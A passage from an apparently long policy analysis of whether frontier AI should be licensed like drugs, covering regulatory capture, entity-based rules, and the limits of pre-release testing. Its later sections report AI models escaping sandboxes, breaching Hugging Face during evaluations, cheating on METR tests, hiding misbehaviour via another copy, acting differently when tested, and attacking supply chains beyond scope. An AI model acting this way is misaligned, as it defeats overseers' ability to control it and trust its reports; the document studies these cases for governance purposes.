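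Evidence on whether these safeguards work is mostly indirect. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that the SEC had paid little or no attention to FINRA's governance and executive pay. FINRA also runs an arbitration system for disputes between customers and brokers, in which each side can strike names from a random list of arbitrators. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected. Brokerage firms go through arbitration often and know the arbitrators' records, while most customers do it once. As with companies the FDA knows well, experience gives the firms an advantage even if nobody at FINRA intends it.

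Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who asked arbitrators to delete customer complaints from their public records. Arbitrators granted most requests, and the brokers who succeeded were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. FINRA tightened its rules on deletion in 2023. These findings suggest that the system favoured brokers, but neither study compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so they can't show that industry funding was the cause.

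Critics make a similar charge about the FDA's user fees, but Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that the flaws in drug review came from specific legislation and that no single party was to blame.

### Would licensing entrench the largest AI developers?

Opponents of AI licensing argue that it would protect the companies already in the lead. A $20 million review, for example, would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 40% to that of a $50 million one. Delay also hurts a start-up with one product more than a company that can keep selling its older models. Carpenter adds that an honest AI regulator would probably move faster with a developer whose last five models it had tested. And few users will campaign for the release of another model when they already have several capable ones.

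The drug industry provides some support for this. Research that Carpenter cites found that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Companies can also come to like a rule they once disliked. Carpenter quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who said that large firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust in American workplaces once they had paid for the equipment to meet it, because newcomers would have to pay too.

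In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. His support is weak evidence of motive, since a developer could ask for licensing because it fears the technology, wants fewer rivals, or both.

The argument is weaker if small companies couldn't build frontier models anyway, because a licence would then exclude few additional companies. Carpenter and Ezell note that the cost of training these models is rising quickly and may leave only a few developers. But they also point out that better algorithms could let smaller organisations compete, and those organisations would have fewer people to handle the paperwork. Licensing would therefore do the most damage to competition if the technology became cheaper and the rules stayed the same.

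Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may even depend on an industry having few companies, because officials can keep track of them. This gives an AI regulator a reason to prefer a concentrated industry even if no company lobbies for one.

Supporters of licensing reply that a law can exempt small developers by setting a threshold for training compute or company size. The oil import quotas show that politicians are willing to favour small companies. An exemption protects a university laboratory or a start-up with a modest model, but the companies most likely to threaten the leaders are those about to cross the threshold. They would face the full cost of a first review just as they became serious competitors. A threshold based on company size could also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, or having the authority pay for the tests, would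 reduce the burden on challengers without exempting their models.

Replacing approval with notification does not get rid of capture. It makes it much harder for incumbents to use the rules to keep competitors out, but the regulator still depends on developers for information. That dependence may get worse, because the developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers have reasons to limit what they share and that some may never document their internal tests. Boeing left the FAA with a false picture of MCAS even though the FAA had to approve the aircraft, and an authority that only receives notices would be easier to mislead. An authority can reduce this risk by running tests with its own staff or choosing the outside testers itself. Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the FAA or FINRA would need such a check, because both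 systems leave much of the work to the industry.

Requiring approval before release gives politicians more opportunity to interfere, because officials can hold back a disfavoured company's model by not deciding. But politicians can also interfere without a licensing law. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after its competitor Amazon privately reported a security weakness. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that letting one company's unchecked claims decide the matter was a form of capture. He proposes an agency with protected funding, leaders who serve fixed terms, and a duty to explain its findings in writing. These safeguards would make interference easier to detect, but Congress or a court would still have to act on it.

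### Telling public protection from protection of incumbents

Carpenter's work suggests that to test a licensing system for capture once it is running, researchers would have to examine how the authority treats similar cases as well as who gains.

| Evidence to collect | If the authority protects the public | If it protects incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Review times for developers with equally long histories of submissions | Large and small developers wait about as long | Large developers still wait less |
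| Reviews after a developer has had a serious incident | The next review is stricter | The next review is no stricter for a well-connected developer |
| Independent tests of the models it approved and refused | The refused models are more dangerous | The two groups are about equally dangerous |
| Response to a cheaper test that works as well | The authority accepts it | The authority keeps the expensive test, with the incumbents' support |

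The first two comparisons could miss capture that happened earlier, when the authority wrote its rules. If the largest developers persuaded it to require a test that only they could afford, it could treat every applicant equally and still exclude their rivals. The last two comparisons are better at detecting this because they measure whether the standard itself makes anyone safer.

Statistical evidence will also be scarce, because the drug studies used hundreds of approvals over several decades, while a frontier AI authority might review a few dozen models a year, most from the same handful of companies. For the first several years, researchers would learn more from documents, such as written reasons for each decision, records of meetings with developers, and drafts showing who asked for which test. A legislature would have to require officials to keep and publish these documents from the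 start, because drug and aircraft manufacturers have long treated much of what they send regulators as trade secrets, and AI developers are likely to do the same.

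## Which conditions of drug approval frontier AI meets

Even an honest, well-staffed authority couldn't run an approval regime without knowing what it was approving and who was building it. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for medicines: the regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it, measure the risks, see when companies develop and test something, and enforce its bans. They find that frontier AI fits these conditions poorly at present but stress that this could change.

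This could change, partly because the law helped create several of these conditions for medicines. A drug under study has a clear legal identity because its maker has to file an investigational new drug application (IND). Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments because they have to deal with the FDA. A law could similarly create some of the conditions AI now lacks. Other gaps come from how the technology works and are much harder to close.

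### Companies, tests and bans

AI comes closest to meeting the condition that the regulator can identify the companies it regulates. Drug makers can rarely stay anonymous because drugs cost so much to develop and depend so heavily on patents. Frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies building them at five to ten.

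The company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. A software firm might build a medical assistant on another company's model and choose its own safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator may also want to approve what such deployers do, though deployers often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model properly. Doctors similarly stand between drug companies and patients, but they are professionally trained, licensed and subject to malpractice law, while little of this yet applies to AI deployers.

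Frontier AI may fall furthest short of the conditions for drug approval in measuring risk. Drug trials test for known side effects in large samples, whereas AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic harm.

Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, whereas an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing. An approval rule would give developers a reason to show their results, but also to fake them. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, cites the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI developer could try something similar, because a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Salvador proposes giving officials full access to the model and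 letting them repeat some of the tests without telling the developer which ones.

Even the FDA has trouble getting tests done once it has approved a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

Secret development is also difficult for a drug company, because doctors, pharmacies and insurers would mostly refuse an unapproved product. An AI model can reach users without any of these intermediaries, but training it takes a large data centre, which cloud companies and officials can notice. Salvador therefore considers secret training a fairly easy problem to solve. He based this partly on a 2023 executive order that required companies to report their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

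Watching data centres may also become less effective. Caputo (2025) says regulators can track developers by their resources as long as progress comes from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This works less well if progress comes from elsewhere. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that loose rules for counting compute would let developers keep substantial parts of their work outside oversight. Better algorithms also let smaller models do more. Salvador notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a common test.

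Governments can stop a well-known domestic company from releasing a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in August 2026 that the US administration was "regularly preventing" releases without specifying its criteria. Stopping a company from using a model internally is harder, because outsiders may see no sign of it. Salvador ranks this problem among the most serious for approval and recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came out after an employee defied supervisors and told regulators about it.

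Foreign developers are a bigger problem for AI regulation than for drug regulation. A dangerous drug sold only abroad mostly harms people there, while a model trained abroad can help someone attack a target anywhere. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that no country acting alone can limit what AI systems exist. A national rule could still govern what domestic companies release, which matters as long as many of the leading developers are in one country. Carpenter and Ezell point out that weaker rules abroad don't always displace stricter ones. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA and later moved towards its standard, although that took decades.

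### A product that keeps changing

An AI model may change a great deal after it is tested, whereas a drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the patient. That consistency lets the FDA apply trial results to later patients, combine thousands of reports about one drug, and know exactly what to withdraw if something goes wrong.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Salvador cites experiments in which researchers used it to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. A regulator would have to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as a new product. Requiring an application for every version could overwhelm the regulator, but requiring none would extend its approval to models that nobody has tested.

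Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to other software or running a program that prompts it many times and keeps the best answer. Salvador gives the example of "chain of thought" prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step. The technique improved existing models as soon as researchers discovered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that more computing time per question can have a similar effect, so a test with a small computing budget may understate what the same model can do with a larger one.

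A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it without customers noticing. Many of these updates fix security problems, so holding them back for review could make users less safe. But a developer could get one model approved and then serve another. Small changes in a model are hard to detect from outside because its answers vary anyway, whereas a chemist can compare a pill with the approved formula. Salvador mentions giving each model an identifier, as the FDA does for medical devices, but doubts that this would stop a company determined to cheat.

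Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest to recall. In 1937, nearly all of the FDA's inspectors and chemists searched for the toxic sulfanilamide medicine and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Each bottle they collected could no longer kill anyone. Collecting copies of a model's weights would achieve much less, because anyone with a remaining copy can make more.

Carpenter and Ezell point to early research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but it is unclear how well this will work. Until it does, a regulator would have to judge an open model by the most dangerous version someone could make from it. Salvador proposes testing with the methods users will have, including fine-tuning for open models, but this would miss techniques invented after the tests.

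Open weights make approval harder because the product has no fixed form for officials to approve. They also make it more valuable because a mistake is nearly impossible to reverse.

### The FDA's partial answer for software

The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem with medical devices. Its rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after review, and a company that changes one generally has to make another submission, as the Congressional Research Service explains. That is awkward for AI software, which companies expect to keep improving. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, Congress authorised them in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on using them for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

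In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess each one. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of its review, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it stays within the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

Suppose a program looks for lung tumours in scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals if each new version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the program to look for heart disease too, it would have to go back to the FDA.

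A similar plan could work for some changes to a general-purpose model, such as closing a gap in its safeguards or making it cheaper to run. The developer would repeat an agreed set of tests after each change and send the results to the regulator. Under a similar proposal by Salvador, developers would tell the regulator when they planned to fine-tune a model to fix a safety problem. The model would usually stay in use, and the amount of retesting would depend on the size of the change.

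The approach is much less suitable for updates that make a model more capable. The tumour program has one job, so a fixed test can catch most of what might go wrong. Training that improves a general-purpose model's programming may also make it better at breaking into computers, and developers can't always predict such effects. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem" and recommends repeating the risk assessment whenever someone discovers significant new information about what a released model can do. A change control plan could let the developer make small changes freely but require a new review if any test showed a large gain in a dangerous ability, whether or not the developer had intended it.

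A plan also binds only the company that submitted it, so it doesn't cover changes made by customers or by people who have downloaded the weights. The FDA has never used one for a general-purpose model. In March 2026 it gave a patient-facing generative AI application "breakthrough" status, which is not permission to sell it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people would rather regulate such products like health care providers than like devices.

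### Danger before release

The FDA first checks a drug before anyone takes it, and an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf and do little harm. A frontier model can be dangerous as soon as it is trained, or even earlier. Anyone who steals the weights can use a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Salvador cites research by the think tank RAND, which found developers' security insufficient and doubted that even large investments would keep out the most capable states.

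Ball and Ramakrishnan add that any dangerous behaviour is likely to appear during training, when it is hardest to assess. The Cato Institute, usually wary of regulation, cites recent incidents in which models in internal use at developers escaped their test environments. A review that starts when a developer wants to release its model would come too late for any of these dangers. It could even make them worse if a long review kept a powerful model in use inside the company for more months with no outside check.

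This is a good argument for an earlier check, but it need not require permission. An AI authority could require 30 days' notice, as the FDA does for human trials, before a developer starts a very large training run or starts using a new model internally.

### Approval in stages

Salvador would require permission before training a model above a compute threshold and again before releasing it. He bases his scheme mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft and imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy.

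| Stage | What the developer supplies | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computing it will use | Whether the scheme covers the model |
| Before training | The design, data and schedule, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results from versions saved along the way | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model will have to prove |
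| Before release | Evidence that the model meets each requirement | Whether the developer may release it, to whom and on what conditions |
| After release | Incident reports and results of repeated tests | Whether to inspect, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the approval |

The forecasts are the most original part of the scheme. Before training starts, the developer would predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and might have to tighten security. Officials could pause training in extreme cases, such as when a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training. Developers would have a reason to predict accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary security and one that is too low risks a pause.

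Officials and the developer would agree on the release requirements during training to save time. If the finished model did not meet one of them, the developer could modify the model and repeat many of the tests, or accept a narrower release, perhaps only to trusted users.

Salvador acknowledges that he doesn't list the requirements a safe model would have to meet, and he says that both writing that list and proving that a model satisfies it need much more work. His schedule also suits one long training run every year or two, but developers now release models several times a year. Approval at every stage could be too slow for frequent updates unless most of them went through something like a change control plan.

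He also relies heavily on the FAA's safety record, which he summarises as two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in foreign airlines' crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, which would avoid much of the trouble of defining the product. Their rules would cover any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They cite SB 1047 as an example of what can go wrong when rules target models instead. The California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models according to the computing used to train them. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

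Deciding which computing to count toward one model is also difficult. A law would have to say whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. It is even less clear what to do if one model discovers a better design for the next. A company's total annual spending would include all of this work, so officials wouldn't have to divide it between models.

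Rules for companies can cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. They also suit products that change constantly, because officials can examine how a developer tests and approves its updates without deciding which updates create a new product. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

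Deciding to regulate companies still leaves open whether they should need permission. A law could require large developers only to report what they are doing, or it could forbid them to release any model without approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. Lawfare describes an industry-run regulator as under consideration in the US executive branch. That regulator would also cover companies, and its rules would bind every frontier developer.

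The main weakness of a spending limit is that it misses people who spend little, such as someone who downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. Regulating companies can therefore help with changes that large developers make, but not with changes that other people make to open models.

### Which objections also apply to notification

Guha and colleagues are sceptical of licensing, but they also find practical problems with the lighter duties. Disclosure may require information that is impossible to collect, and officials need expertise to check what they receive. Registration may cover the wrong models, and companies may evade it. Audits, in which outsiders check a developer's work, are expensive and depend on clear criteria and independent auditors.

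Guha and colleagues also question whether regulating models is the best way to prevent some of the harms people fear. In 2023, MIT researchers warned that chatbots had given students with no scientific training information about causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison is out of date. But controls on laboratories and raw materials might still prevent more harm than controls on models, and this objection applies to notification as much as to approval.

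| Objection | Effect on approval | Effect on notification |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can't easily define which models and versions count | Serious, because a harmless model caught by mistake has to wait | Less serious, because a mistake may cost only some paperwork |
| Developers can hide models or test results | Serious, though officials can refuse approval until they see the evidence | Serious, and officials have less power to demand evidence |
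| Nobody can recall published weights | Makes a wrong approval permanent | Makes a missed danger permanent, and officials may have had only days to find it |
| Foreign developers can ignore the rule | Serious | Serious |
| Officials lack staff and expertise | Good models wait | Dangerous models go out without a proper check |
| Nobody agrees on how safe is safe enough | Every decision depends on it | Matters only when officials want to intervene |
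| Reviews delay useful models and burden small developers | Serious | Minor, unless the waiting period is long or the filing is expensive |

Only the last two objections apply mainly to approval. Most of the others arise because a fast-changing technology is hard to monitor, and a government that chose notification would still face them.

Without an agreed standard, notification could start sooner than licensing. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research by Guha and colleagues, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency, rules on who is eligible and standards for testing before release, which would all take months or years to establish. A duty to notify could begin with much less, and the filings could help officials work out what the standards should be. Carpenter and Ezell see some historical support for starting this way, since American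 drug law also began with lighter rules and added approval later. But they warn that learning step by step is dangerous if the first serious failure is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

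## How much safety assurance tests before release can give

An authority that approves models has to treat test results as evidence that a model is safe. Simple arithmetic limits how far it can do that. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and never see a dangerous failure. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If testers run a model 1,000 times and each run independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower than that. But if people then use the model a billion times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show it.

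Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate limit for larger tests.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate that fits the result | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

AI developers can run much larger tests than drug companies because most runs are cheap and need no patients. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of test results by the security company Socket, describes a simulation covering 54,218 tasks. The model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received 34 flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, for serious misbehaviour such as extracting a password-like credential and using it to read private messages. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags. Tests of this size can measure fairly common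 failures well and show whether a new model has fewer of them. They reveal much less about a failure that happens once in ten million uses, even if that failure matters most.

### Attackers and unfamiliar uses

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the ways people will use the model. Asking one question 1,000 times reveals little about how the model will answer others. This problem is familiar from drug trials, where participants are often younger or healthier than the patients outside the trial. It is worse with AI because some users look for inputs that make the model fail.

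Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt. But an attacker can search for one, reuse it and share it, so the failure rate may approach 100% for attackers while staying tiny for ordinary customers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers had inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025. Testers could have tried similar attacks before release, but not attacks invented later.

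Tests can also be too short. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so in about 1% of ten-step tests but in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but it also followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model's sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, blocked the post. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted to GitHub.

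OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That conclusion suits a company that wants to release products step by step, but the account is more credible because the failures it describes are evidence against OpenAI's own tests.

### From test scores to real harm

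The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difference between test performance and real-world behaviour an "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, and a good score doesn't reliably predict what happens when people use the model. The review cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

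The gap can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has led governments to worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether that written knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that mimic the steps for building a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

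Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though its result looks reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Both groups had so few successes that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would have required roughly 900 participants. Some results also suggested that AI helped somewhat. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they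 estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't have a very large effect on beginners' performance on typical tasks. It didn't test trained biologists. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

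The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Almost eight months passed between the first session and the paper, about as long as the FDA's target for reviewing a priority drug, and developers kept releasing models in the meantime. Regulators could ask for the results sooner, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, so they could hardly require such a trial for every new version. They could occasionally commission one to check whether cheaper written tests still predict results in real laboratories.

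### A measurement that depends on how testers score cheating

Software tests are quicker, but they can be just as hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

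| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the assigned work. But finding a hidden flaw in a test is also a skill, and it may matter more to someone worried about hacking. If a law set its limit at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall under it by METR's usual method and exceed it by either of the others, so developers and officials could argue over which method to use.

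METR still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

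### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better when they do. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 international review similarly found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. An AI developer might accidentally produce something like the emissions cheat that Volkswagen's engineers built deliberately, if training rewards a model for good behaviour only in situations that look like tests.

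A clean test result is ambiguous, because the model may have hidden its misbehaviour. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still reassured that most of the bad behaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Testers who see only the finished model can't tell whether it has. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a law could require under either approval or notification.

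A model might also look worse than it is because it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes went ahead because it reasoned that the action was harmless, and AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation may have affected the results. A model that believes its targets are imaginary might act differently towards real ones. But Astra broke instructions to stay within a set scope, sometimes after a reminder.

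These results seem to conflict with the 54,218-task simulation, in which Astra drew fewer than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and its exercises covered only one kind of attack. Astra is also more capable, so it may have completed attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have attempted and failed. An authority that relied on only one of these tests could have concluded that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or more dangerous, depending on the test. AISI published its finding on 28 September, after OpenAI had released the model.

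### A release that tests stopped

The best example so far of tests keeping a model off the market came the same day. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, citing a Wall Street Journal account that did not name the tests.

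OpenAI made this decision without a licensing law, which is evidence against the idea that only a regulator's veto can make a developer act on bad results. But this is a single, rare case, and OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution after a summer in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company also set the standard itself, and outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

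The decision relied partly on a comparison with the previous model, which is much easier than deciding how safe a model must be. A regulator could use the same method and block any model that does clearly worse than the one it replaces. But the older model may not have been safe either, and GPT-6 Astra is the model that attacked simulated targets in AISI's exercises.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause and use training that rewards correct behaviour. That may fix the problem, but it could also just teach the model to pass those two evaluations. A second check would be stronger evidence if it used tests that had played no part in the training.

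### A breach during testing

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, because the breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

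In each of the evaluation's 898 tasks, the models had to break into a piece of software and retrieve an answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks. Agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to leave each other messages. They were looking for a way to pass, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do and what safeguards a released version would need, so it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Testers have to reduce safeguards in some such way to measure a model's full abilities, so the test itself is a source of danger.

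| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

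Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but that it had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations. It made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and that period leaves out the first warnings.

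Government testers have had a similar accident. On 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. A law that required more testing without setting rules for containing it could cause more accidents like these.

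Some of OpenAI's own rules now apply before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the breach, and it held back a larger run until 28 August, when it restarted the work under new safety and security requirements. For Astra and similar models, the company describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. An authority could make measures like these legal duties if it had early notice of training and internal use.

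### Arguments instead of pass marks

An authority can set a pass mark by choosing a test and a minimum score, and any model that reaches it may be released. This is quick and treats developers alike, but developers also learn exactly what to train for. Nuclear and railway engineers often use a safety case instead, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. The developer has to explain why its tests matter, and the reviewer looks for flaws in the argument.

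An invented example is a developer who argues that its new model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives beginners little practical help | A laboratory trial | Was the trial large enough, and did it use this model? |
| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Attempts by outside testers to get around them | Did the testers have as much time and skill as a real attacker? |
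| Monitoring catches misuse that gets through | Records from a limited release | Can the developer monitor every copy? |

Suppose each of these three protections has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if one hidden fault defeats them all, the figure could be as high as 10%. One such fault could be a model's tendency to behave well whenever it recognises a test, which would make much of the evidence unreliable at once. A pass mark gives a reviewer no reason to look for a shared fault, while a safety case at least states its assumptions in writing.

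Safety cases for frontier AI are still at an early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the approach that AI alignment researchers have taken so far and argues that they should borrow more from established safety engineering. Its worked example covers both "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The earlier AI safety cases it builds on were theoretical sketches.

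Older industries also show how safety cases can fail. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer that writes its own safety case will be tempted to make the same assumption about its model. Reviewers would need enough expertise to challenge the case, and reading a long argument takes longer than checking a score. For an authority short of staff, the only practical choice might be to use pass marks for routine updates and safety cases for the few models that are clearly more capable than any before them.

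### Finding danger, ruling it out and checking safeguards

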